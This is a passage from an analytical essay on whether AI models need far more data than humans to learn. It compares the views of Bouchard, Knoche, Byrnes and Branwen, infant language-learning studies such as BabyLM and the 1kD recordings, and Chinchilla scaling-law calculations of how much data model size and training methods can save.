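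From all this, Bouchard puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2034 at well below 1 in 5,000. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict the date. In a footnote, Bouchard says the point about learning from video is that "we have no idea when it will be solved", not that a solution within seven years is known to be extremely unlikely. Someone with no idea, who spread their guess evenly over the next hundred years, would give the first nine years a 9% chance.

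The list of six problems could support a lower figure. If each independently had a 20% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all six would be 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600. But they probably aren't independent, since one discovery might improve both data efficiency and generalisation. If a single discovery solved all six, the chance would be 20%. So the forecast depends heavily on how many separate discoveries are still needed, which Bouchard's essays don't establish.

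Bouchard also doubts that AI could make the discoveries itself, because people must first invent an AI that can invent things. Forethought's scenario meets that condition, since human researchers build the first AI researchers. Bouchard's better objection is that research changes constantly, so a system that can't adapt from a little data can't do research the way people do. Patel left this question open.

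### What happens once a method works

None of these writers shows that learning ability would level off or rise slowly after reaching the human level, and some of their views fit a fast rise quite well. In his introduction to the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarises Sutton's view that a continual learner would need no special training phase and would make the language-model approach obsolete. That is close to Byrnes's picture of a new method overtaking the old one, though Patel's summary includes no rate of improvement. Bouchard comes nearest to denying a sudden change, writing that we have no reason to expect the missing knowledge to arrive without warning. But his claim is about how the discovery would happen and has little bearing on the years after it.

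Under Dupoux and colleagues' design, each improvement to φ could require another round of simulated lives, which might make progress slow. But later rounds might take less compute, because a learner that needed less experience would have shorter lives to simulate.

People who expect a fast change can reply that missing methods sometimes arrive suddenly. Forethought points out that a shortage of high-quality internet text gave a reason to expect slower AI progress in 2025, but new techniques, such as reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, kept up the overall pace. This example is a good reply to anyone who argues that a solution must be decades away because nobody has one now.

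The precedent of reinforcement learning is a weaker reply to Patel. It let developers use computing power and problems with checkable answers to make models more skilled, but on Patel's account it still takes hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, and it needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Sutton was also working on reinforcement learning decades before anyone applied it to language models. The precedent therefore shows that a familiar method can suddenly start producing much better performance once models are capable enough to benefit from it, but not that the number of examples a model needs can suddenly fall.

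## The view that the gap is smaller than it looks and closes gradually

Despite their differences, Byrnes and Bouchard both think today's algorithms lack something fundamental. Samuel Knoche, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks they are both wrong about this. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), he argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from choices that made economic sense for developers. He expects developers to close most of the remaining gap with techniques that they already roughly understand but that require more computing power.

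### Why people look so efficient

People bring a lot of earlier learning to any new task. Knoche's evidence includes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the cues that players normally rely on from a simple platform game. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, hid which surfaces a character could stand on, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they hid the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of these cues barely affected a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. Even in the hardest version, people still knew that objects persist and how to steer a character, so the experiment didn't measure human learning from zero.

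A player with a head start needs fewer observations to learn how a game works, even if every player learns by the same rule. Suppose each observation doubles the odds a player gives to the right explanation of the game. A player who starts with odds of 1 to 8 reaches even odds after three observations, while one who starts at about 1 to a million needs twenty. For this reason, Knoche calls sample efficiency "poorly defined without a specification of priors".

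One commenter supported him by citing a study in which researchers gave a program built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. Another objected that the program didn't use deep learning, so it couldn't show what deep learning lacks. The study does suggest that good priors can make a fairly ordinary learning method look impressive, but it doesn't show how a developer could get such priors for the whole world.

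Developers also keep their networks small. A larger network needs less data to reach a given error, but it costs more to train per token and more to run for each customer. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while Claude Mythos, one of the largest models, has a rumoured 10 trillion parameters, or weights. An animal can collect only so much data in its lifetime, so evolution would have favoured a huge network that learns a lot from each experience. Companies had trillions of words to train on, so it made sense for them to train smaller networks on more data.

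Self-driving cars are an extreme case, because the network that steers has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is over a thousand times larger, but nobody knows how many weights a synapse is worth. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles under its supervised software, and Knoche thinks the company needs so much driving largely because its network is small. A commenter raised Patel's tenfold limit on how much a larger network alone can reduce the data needed. That limit would leave most of the gap unexplained if the scaling law holds far outside the range where researchers fitted it.

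Developers also had little reason to use less data. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but new text was usually still more economical.

### Paying for data with computation

Most of the remedies Knoche lists use more computation on each piece of data. One is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict what its environment will do next. It then tries out actions in those predictions, estimates which ones lead to reward, and changes its behaviour without having to act in the world each time. Some game-playing agents learn this way from about two hours of play. Language models mostly don't learn this way, because their post-training relies on attempts they have actually made.

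Practice of this kind requires more computation for each real experience, because the system has to update its predictions, simulate many outcomes and replay old experiences. Larger networks and synthetic text also require more computation. Knoche accepts that some new methods reduce both data and computation, but he expects developers to use up these easy gains. He concludes that training a human-level system would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can supply, which contradicts Byrnes's picture of a brain in a basement.

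A commenter mentioned Solomonoff induction as an extreme case of the same trade-off. This mathematical ideal of learning considers every possible program and favours short ones. It needs little data to learn anything simple, but it needs infinite computation.

If better learning requires more computation, companies can improve it only as fast as they can add hardware or free it from other uses. A tenfold improvement within weeks is therefore unlikely, but an improvement that needs much more computation can still come within a year or two. Another commenter on the essay thought somebody could invent a working prototype at any time and companies could then scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable answers in 2025. Knoche expects uneven progress, with superhuman programmers perhaps arriving well before agents that remember their own experiences.

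### Thirty hours of driving

Byrnes replied in the comments that he had never meant to compare a teenager's thirty hours with a car company's billions of miles, since the teenager also has a life's experience. His test would give an existing learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by thirty hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would already have used it instead of doing the much harder work that Waymo and Tesla have done. He rejected in advance the excuses that such a system would be too big for a car or too expensive to train.

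Knoche thought there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, perhaps with a few ordinary additions to its training. That is less total experience than a teenager's eighteen years or so. But even at one hour a day, two years comes to 730 hours behind the wheel, or 24 times the teenager's thirty. Byrnes wanted a system that turns general experience into a new skill, so Knoche's prediction could come true without meeting that challenge. Knoche also granted that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning models of the world that carry over to new situations. The two men therefore agree that nobody has the whole algorithm yet, but disagree about how unfamiliar it will look and how much computation it will need.

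Byrnes also thinks imagined practice should count as experience. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People replay games and memories too, but this takes the place of new experience because they pay little attention to what is in front of them while they do it. A commenter suggested that people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, but Byrnes found this implausible.

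Byrnes's way of counting seems right for comparing the brain's algorithm with a machine's, and he accepts that replay is useful to a company short of real data.

He conceded that a rival explanation "hangs together". On this account, brains are like language models with 100 trillion parameters, and their size explains both why they learn from less data and why nobody has matched them. He doesn't believe it, partly because brains learn continually and cortical circuits look nothing like Transformer layers.

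### A huge network with little data

The writer Gwern Branwen set out an earlier version of this idea in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He suggests that brains are overparameterised, with far more connections than their data seems to require, and that they train at a high learning rate, so each experience changes the connections a lot. One would expect such a network to memorise its few examples and learn nothing general.

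Branwen expects otherwise because of grokking, an effect researchers found in small networks trained on arithmetic. At first the network memorises the training problems and gets almost every other problem wrong. If training goes on long enough, it sometimes starts to solve problems it has never seen. A memorised solution depends on precise weights, so even small changes can spoil it. Training methods that keep shrinking the weights make it hard for the network to retain such a solution, and eventually it may reach one that survives the changes, usually a simpler and more general rule.

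A high learning rate could have the same effect by "catapulting" the network out of the memorised solution. Lowering the rate would let the network settle, and raising it again would start a new search. Branwen thinks the network's large size would provide smooth routes between solutions.

A learner like this would perform badly for a long time and forget most of what it saw, but it would generalise well in the end. Branwen thinks this description fits people, who forget their early childhood and can't recite a page they have just read. Language models, by contrast, can memorise whole pages after training on them once, but make baffling mistakes.

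He rates the hypothesis as "unlikely". To test it, he proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. Researchers would then try the model on hard problems and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

A test that takes less compute would use small models and arithmetic problems. Researchers would set aside roughly the hardest 0.1% of the problems and look for a training schedule that makes error on them fall along a steeper curve. A steeper curve means a larger a in the earlier formula e = c·n^(−a), so a smaller c alone wouldn't count. If a rose from 0.1 to 0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. A model on the steeper curve could start out worse than an ordinary one and still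 overtake it.

If Branwen is right, developers already have most of the ingredients, as Knoche believes, but progress might be sudden. Early training runs would look like failures, so most developers would probably stop before the benefits appeared. Anyone who continued might see many abilities emerge together. Branwen also expects the method to save both data and computation, a combination Knoche thinks will become rare.

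### Would a different way of learning change the speed?

Even if people learn in a way that models don't, the difference may have little effect on how fast AI improves. A critic made this case in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes argues that a future AI could figure out a new job without a special research project to prepare it. The critic saw no important difference between an AI that keeps learning on the job and one that builds its own practice environments and trains on them. Either could do the work, and the method would hardly matter if it was quick and cheap.

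Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. People who expect language models to do this job might collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human owner has had to do either. Such data can be slow or expensive to gather, and sometimes it doesn't exist. He agreed that if these projects were always about as quick and cheap as human learning, the choice of method wouldn't matter much for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

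The critic accepted that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect. People would also benefit from making their own training material for hard tasks, and the critic thought they did this too rarely. An AI has more reason to make the effort, because once it learns a skill, many copies of it can use that skill. The disagreement is largely about how often AIs could produce useful material quickly. They can generate programming problems and check the answers within minutes, but finding out whether a restaurant's customers come back may take months.

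The critic also suggested an obstacle of the kind Byrnes had said he couldn't see. Early brain-like systems might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap could take a while. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of algorithmic improvements to language models is a poor guide to brain-like AI. To the extent that those improvements happened, he attributes them to language models' reliance on data and compute, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share.

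Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of about twenty innovations. With only some of them, researchers might have a system that was very expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a system without all the essential parts wouldn't yet do anything impressive. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The copy might not run until the last piece was in place, even though inventors had arrived at the modern design through cruder engines that worked.

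The critic expected takeoff to last from about six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, while Byrnes expects zero to two years. So even the slower forecast mostly falls within "months or at most a few years", although it covers AI's abilities in general rather than the number of examples a system would need.

### Learning how to learn

In the same exchange, Byrnes called talk of sample efficiency "often misleading", because people sometimes do things nobody has done before and so have no samples to learn from. *Foom & Doom 1* gives Nicaraguan Sign Language as one example, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language. The critic thought one could still roughly compare how well people and AIs learn from the same data, but agreed that the line between learning and other mental abilities is fuzzy.

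People also learn how to learn. Branwen says that memorising a page of text is practically impossible without long practice in mnemonic techniques. In one such technique, the memory palace, a person imagines placing each item along a familiar route. He also thinks an adult would learn an unfamiliar game or computer faster than a child, because the adult would choose more carefully what to try, while the child explores largely at random. Someone who knows to change one thing at a time when looking for a fault will need fewer attempts to find it, and a teacher can explain that method in a sentence.

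"Learning ability apart from knowledge" may therefore not be a single quantity. How quickly someone learns a new task would depend on how experience changes their brain, how they study and what they know about similar tasks, and the importance of each would vary from task to task. We could still test whether a system needs a tenth as many examples as a person across many new tasks, because we can compare the two without knowing where the efficiency comes from. But a result on one kind of task would be a poor guide to another. For example, a model might need a tenth as many examples as a person to learn a programming language, but ten times as many to learn to run a kitchen.

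If skill at learning consists mostly of learned procedures, developers could improve it without finding a new learning algorithm, and progress would probably come one field at a time. Progress could still be fast, because a company could train a better study habit into one model and copy the weights to every other instance within a day, whereas schools spend years teaching study habits to each new group of pupils. The learning algorithm would still limit what these habits could achieve. A memory palace doesn't help someone who can't form new memories. Similarly, a model whose weights are fixed at release can't store in them a better way of studying that it discovers on the job.

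## How much data a child and a language model learn from

Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, while Knoche attributes most of the difference to unfair comparisons. They disagree so much partly because they count different things as data. Counting words is easiest and gives the largest gap.

### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month. That adds up to 60 million words by the age of five and around 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week through their teens could reach 400 million. A child in a home where people talk little may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by 20 without any reading. An ordinary adult has probably heard or read between 100 and 200 million words.

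Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout (2025) on about 40 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) falls between them at about 36 trillion. Anyone can download the weights of these models, while many companies with closed models keep their totals secret. At three quarters of a word per token, 15 to 40 trillion tokens is about 11 to 30 trillion words. For an ordinary adult, the lowest and highest ratios are:

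11.25 trillion / 200 million ≈ 56,000

30 trillion / 100 million = 300,000

The ratio changes a good deal with the choice of person:

| Person | Words met | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |
| Adult from a quiet home who never reads | 30 million | 375,000 | 1 million |
| Five-year-old from a talkative home | 60 million | 190,000 | 500,000 |
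| Five-year-old from a quiet home | 6 million | 1.9 million | 5 million |

Frank estimated a data gap of three to five orders of magnitude between children and language models, at a time when the largest training run he knew of used 3.6 trillion tokens. Developers have since increased the amount of text about tenfold, which has widened the ratio equally, yet models have become much better. Training on more text than a task requires raises the ratio without making the model a worse learner.

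For the same reason, none of these ratios is a data-efficiency multiplier. A model's training text covers law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no adult has mastered together. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to do something that an adult can do. GPT-3 could use an invented verb after reading one definition, and it had trained on 300 billion tokens, or between 1,100 and 2,300 times an ordinary adult's words. A model trained on less text might have managed this too, so the ratio for that ability can't be higher than this and may be much lower.

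### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the System M proposal, argues that a count of words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, while the optic nerves carried about 20 megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He counted the language model's data as 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this estimate, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

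The optic-nerve figure was probably about ten times too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) used recordings from guinea-pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. LeCun's later talks use 2 megabytes a second and raise the model's training data to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. With these figures, the child receives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about 1.3 times the model's 0.9 × 10¹⁴. A 20-year-old, with six or seven times as many waking hours as the child, would have received about eight times as much as the model.

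A baby who looks at the ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes of visual data and learns very little from most of it, while the same amount of text holds over a billion words. Counting visual data would close the whole gap between children and language models if a byte of vision taught as much as a byte of text. The comparison therefore depends on how much of a child's ability comes from visual data, and people blind from birth provide some evidence.

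Children born blind start to talk about half a year late on average, but they usually become fluent, and blind adults work as lawyers and mathematicians. *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (Bedny et al., 2019) asked adults who had been blind from birth to compare the meanings of verbs. These adults distinguished "peek" from "stare" in nearly the same way as sighted adults, presumably because they had learned the difference from how other people use the words. There is no sign that blind people need far more words than sighted people to learn a language, as we would expect if people needed so few only because they see so much.

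Similarly, a deaf child whose parents sign fluently learns to sign on about the same schedule as a hearing child learns to speak, though the child takes in signs only while looking at the person making them. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and those who get no usable language until late childhood often have lasting trouble with grammar, even though they see as much as anyone. Their visual data doesn't make up for the missing language, though language makes up surprisingly well for what blind children can't see.

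This evidence is weaker against sensory experience as a whole, because a blind toddler who hears "cup" can still hold one, drop it and ask for it back. Frank lists this kind of grounding as one possible explanation for why humans learn so efficiently. Another is conversation, since adults simplify their speech for a child and respond to what the child does. Researchers have so far had little success in giving small language models the same advantages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), a call for entries to a competition in training models on little text, reports that no earlier entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. It also reports that no model that learned by interacting with another model beat those trained without interaction. Either these kinds of experience matter less than expected, or nobody yet knows how to use them in training.

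### What evolution could have supplied

The other common correction is to count evolution. On this view, a baby's brain is already pretrained at birth, so the comparison should include the experience of all its ancestors.

The size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the genome carries 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, so that is one bit for every 25,000 synapses. GPT-3's weights, at 16 bits each, take up 350 gigabytes, more than 450 times as much as the genome. DNA therefore can't hold anything like a trained network's weights. If we generously counted every letter as useful, the genome would hold as much data as about 140 million words of text. That would roughly double an adult's lifetime supply of words and cut the ratio of model to human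 data by about half.

One reply is that a short instruction can replace a great deal of data. The program that trains a large model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, and the genome's 750 megabytes could easily hold a good learning rule and a set of rewards, such as the emotions that Sutskever thinks evolution may have hard-coded. Frank also mentions the possibility that babies are born with some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or with brains wired to develop it quickly.

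The reply seems right. It explains why a baby needs so little data, but it doesn't support adding the ancestors' experience to that data. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the learning rule and the rewards, and each new baby inherits them. An AI company that found an equivalent rule could use it in every later model.

Experiments with newly hatched chicks suggest that at least one visual skill needs little inherited help. Chicks raised in a chamber whose screens show only one object can recognise that object from unfamiliar angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, simulated the chamber and trained networks on the images a chick would have seen there. The networks learned to treat images that appeared close together in time as similar, and they too could recognise the object from new angles. They had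 none of a chick's genetic inheritance, though engineers chose a training rule suited to a world in which objects persist. Recognising one object in an empty chamber is also much simpler than learning a language.

### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, the competition mentioned above, has run since 2023. One track allows 10 million words of training text and another allows 100 million. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in the latest edition, a model may read at most ten times its track's word limit in total, which allows ten passes through the full text.

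Its best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score on that year's leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. In BLiMP's own validation, individual adults agreed with the answer key about 89% of the time. A model trained on about as many words as an adult has encountered therefore scores within ten points of the adult, a much smaller gap than the ratio of 56,000 would suggest.

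Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) find in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally do worse than people on grammar tests. They also cite the objection that tests made of sentence pairs are easier than what people do, because a person can judge a sentence without seeing a faulty version beside it. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first challenge that a human-scale amount of text is enough to learn robust grammar, but that models don't yet learn it in a human-like way.

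Making the training more childlike has mostly not helped. Many entrants tried a curriculum, in which the model gets easy text before harder text, as children do. They ranked the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but none of these orderings improved scores consistently. Using the model's own predictions to order the text worked much better, though Bazin and colleagues note that this may have no counterpart in a child.

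The winners have also moved away from the language that children hear. In 2024 the winning entry combined the official text with educational web pages and synthetic textbooks, and only about 10% of the mixture was speech addressed to children. The following year's winner at 10 million words used no such speech. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) gained 11 points over its baseline in the new multilingual track by using a larger model that processes one character at a time, and by having a big language model summarise and translate the training text. The word limit doesn't include the text that the big model was trained on, so entries like this overstate what a model can learn from only as many words as a child hears.

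Bazin and colleagues also object to the repetition, because a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers of the early editions answered that people can return to what they remember. A study of infants at home gives some idea of how much repetition a network needs.

### Eight children recorded at home

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded video and audio of 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Earlier collections usually had at most a few dozen hours per household.

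For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) at Princeton trained a separate model for each of eight children. Each model learned from 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech near one child, or 6 to 27 million words. *Science* had published the study by November 2026, when a Russian science magazine reported on it (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*).

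The models start with random weights and receive sound, with no text and no marks showing where words begin. An encoder cuts the sound into 20-millisecond slices and learns to sort them into 512 types. A decoder then learns to predict which type comes next. Training follows the order of each child's days, and at the end of each day the training program replays speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones.

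All eight models learned between 36 and 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, in roughly the first 15 months of simulated life. Most later learned thousands of words. At 12 months, a child the researchers call Coral understood 97 of the 649 words on a standard checklist, according to a parent. By 24 months, Coral's model had learned nearly the whole list, at a pace close to the child's. Across all eight pairs, model and child reached vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days apart.

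The close match in timing is less impressive because the procedure partly guaranteed it. The researchers fitted three settings separately for each child, using that child's vocabulary record. For example, they set how often a model updated its weights so that it would complete about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words.

"Learned" also means different things for the child and the model. A child counts as having learned "ball" when a parent reports that the child understands it, while the model counts as having learned it once it has confidently predicted most of the word's sounds on 15 occasions, without ever having seen a ball. The researchers left grammar and conversation for later work. They also replaced the recordings with synthetic speech generated from transcripts, which removed background noise, overlapping voices and natural intonation and so made the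 speech easier to make out than what the children heard.

Even so, the study shows that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can find the sounds of English and the forms of thousands of words in what one child hears, though it needs nearly all of that speech. With 10% of the daily speech, Coral's model learned none of the checklist words by 24 months, and with 30% it learned 80. It also needed about 25 to 30 passes in total over each day's speech, and struggled to learn any words with only one to five.

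Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, so the model had roughly 20 million words to learn from over two years. It went through them about 25 times, processing around 500 million words in total. Byrnes, who counts imagined practice as experience, would use the 500 million figure. Sleeping brains replay some of the day's activity, but nobody knows whether a baby's brain replays it anywhere near 25 times.

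### One child's camera

The meanings of words are harder to learn from a child's data than their sounds. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes a New York University model that learned from video from a camera that an Australian boy, Sam, wore on his head on and off from six months old until just after his second birthday. The 61 hours of video cover about 1% of the time he was awake. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances by people around him, and trained the model to link words and images that occurred together and separate those that didn't. The words often didn't name what Sam was looking at, as when a parent said "You like the string" while he was looking at a shape sorter.

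The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. *AI learns its first words (and helps explain how humans acquire language)* (Fyles, 2024) reports that the model chose the right picture 62% of the time when the pictures came from Sam's video and 35% when they came from elsewhere. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. So the model learned some real links between words and things from very little data, but most of what it learned applied only to Sam's house, whereas a toddler who knows the word "ball" can point to balls in a picture book.

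PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* points out that the model also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, and from still frames, whereas Sam saw movement. The Princeton models processed sound but had no visual input. The March 2026 review *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* found no study that had combined real sound and real video from children on a realistic scale.

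Vong, who led the work on Sam's video, told Scientific American that the right data could dramatically narrow the gap between machine and human learning. In a newer test called EgoBabyVLM, researchers from Meta, Stanford and elsewhere gave models about 1,000 hours of unedited video from children's head cameras. But models that do well on tidy collections of images fell far short of expectations, according to Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*.

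### How much of the gap is left

Little of the gap in data between people and models remains for grammar and the sounds of words. BabyLM models approach adult scores after training on as many words as an adult has encountered, so a model probably needs more data than a person, but not thousands of times more. Counting repeated passes as fresh data would multiply the total by 10 for the BabyLM models and by about 25 for the Princeton models.

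For flexible abilities, such as following the rules of an unfamiliar board game, the gap in data is still large. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text produced incoherent continuations and learned nothing from their context. GPT-3 had some of this ability after reading at least 1,100 times as much as an ordinary adult, or about 650 times as much if we count the genome as text. Current open models have read up to 300,000 times as much. A fair range for the remaining gap is therefore about 650 to 300,000 times. The low end understates the gap because GPT-3 was much worse than an adult at many tasks, and the high end overstates it because it includes a lot of text unrelated to board games.

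The range is wide mainly because developers have had little reason to find the least text that would produce such an ability. Sensory data adds more uncertainty. LeCun's corrected count would close the gap if visual data were as useful as text, but blind people's abilities suggest that vision accounts for only a small part of the gap.

All these figures describe total efficiency, not marginal efficiency. The word counts give Patel's upper figure of millions only if we compare the largest training runs with people who have heard very little speech, and the models from those runs know far more than a five-year-old does.

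## How far larger models and better training methods cut the need for data

Patel's tenfold limit on how much data a larger network can save comes from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The law describes language models trained in the usual way. Several groups have since changed the training method to get more out of the same text.

### What size alone can do

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula to the results:

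L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text: it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite city is". A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two terms shrink. (Here b is the steepness of the learning curve, which the earlier formula e = c·n^(−a) called a.)

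Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed amount of computing has to trade size against data. If it raises N by 1%, it must lower D by about 1%. The size term then falls by about 0.01·a of its value, and the data term rises by about 0.01·b of its value. At the best balance, which researchers call compute-optimal, the two changes cancel:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term vanishes, so the amount of text can fall from D to some smaller D′ before the loss is back where it started:

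B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on the exponents a and b, not on A, B or E. The 2022 paper gives a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so the saving is a factor of about 8.5.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which lowers the saving to a factor of about 7.1. The DeepMind team confirmed that a setting in its fitting program had made it stop too early. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which matches the ratio the team used for its own model, Chinchilla. The original fit gave about 70. Changing either exponent by one standard error keeps the saving between 6.6 and 7.8. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023)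 fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, with both exponents set equal, and its value of 0.353 also gives 7.1.

Most of this saving comes from the first increases in model size, and it requires more computation. By the corrected formula, a model ten times larger than the compute-optimal one needs 3.5 times less text but 2.9 times as much computation. A model a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less text but 19 times as much computation.

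The limit is higher for many of the models in use. Companies often train small models on up to 2,000 tokens per weight. A model with 7.5 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens is held back much more by its small size than by a shortage of text. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 86 billion tokens, or 175 times fewer. But that is still over 300 times as many words as an ordinary adult encounters, so size alone wouldn't close the gap with humans.

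The formula may also overestimate how much larger models reduce the need for data. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that a shortage of text hurts a large model no more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on repeated passes through 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. *Skaling* (2026) tested another law, in which size and data interact, and that law mostly predicted runs outside the fitted range better than the additive law did. The sevenfold figure is only rough, because it assumes an infinitely large model, which is far outside that range.

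Patel concluded that people must be on a different curve, and the calculation supports him for the standard training recipe. It can't show how much data a different recipe would save, because a and b came from models that all learned in much the same way, from text they mostly saw once. A new method could lower B, which would save the same proportion of text at every scale for a very large model, or raise b, which would save more as the training set grew.

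### Spending more computation on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could become with unlimited computation. That is about 150 million words, roughly as many as an ordinary adult has heard or read.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, memorising details of the training text and getting worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss the researchers could reach with these methods was 3.75.

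The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. In Branwen's account of grokking, this makes memorised solutions hard to keep. Training keeps restoring the weights that encode a pattern found throughout the text, but mostly not those that encode a detail from one sentence. Developers usually set weight decay at 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With that change, and 8 to 16 passes through the text, every increase in size lowered the loss. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. The loss above that floor shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent was 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the 2022 law, so increasing size reduces this remaining loss much faster once something prevents overfitting.

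The second improvement was to train an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained on the same text. Each model starts from different random weights and reads the text in a different order. Three models with 300 million weights each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains many overlapping clues to the next word, and each model learns to use only some of them. In the best ensembles, each model was slightly overfitted, having been trained with more passes over the text and weaker weight decay than would be best for a single model.

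With infinitely many infinitely large models, the estimated loss is 3.17. The ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss, and 2.29 times as much to match the single large model. Both figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, and the higher one required extrapolating twice, first in the number of models and then in their size. The largest saving that Kim and colleagues obtained with models they actually trained was 3.75-fold, from five models of 1.4 billion weights each. Under the team's usual settings, each model would have processed the text 16 times, so the five together would have processed 16 billion tokens to learn from 200 million.

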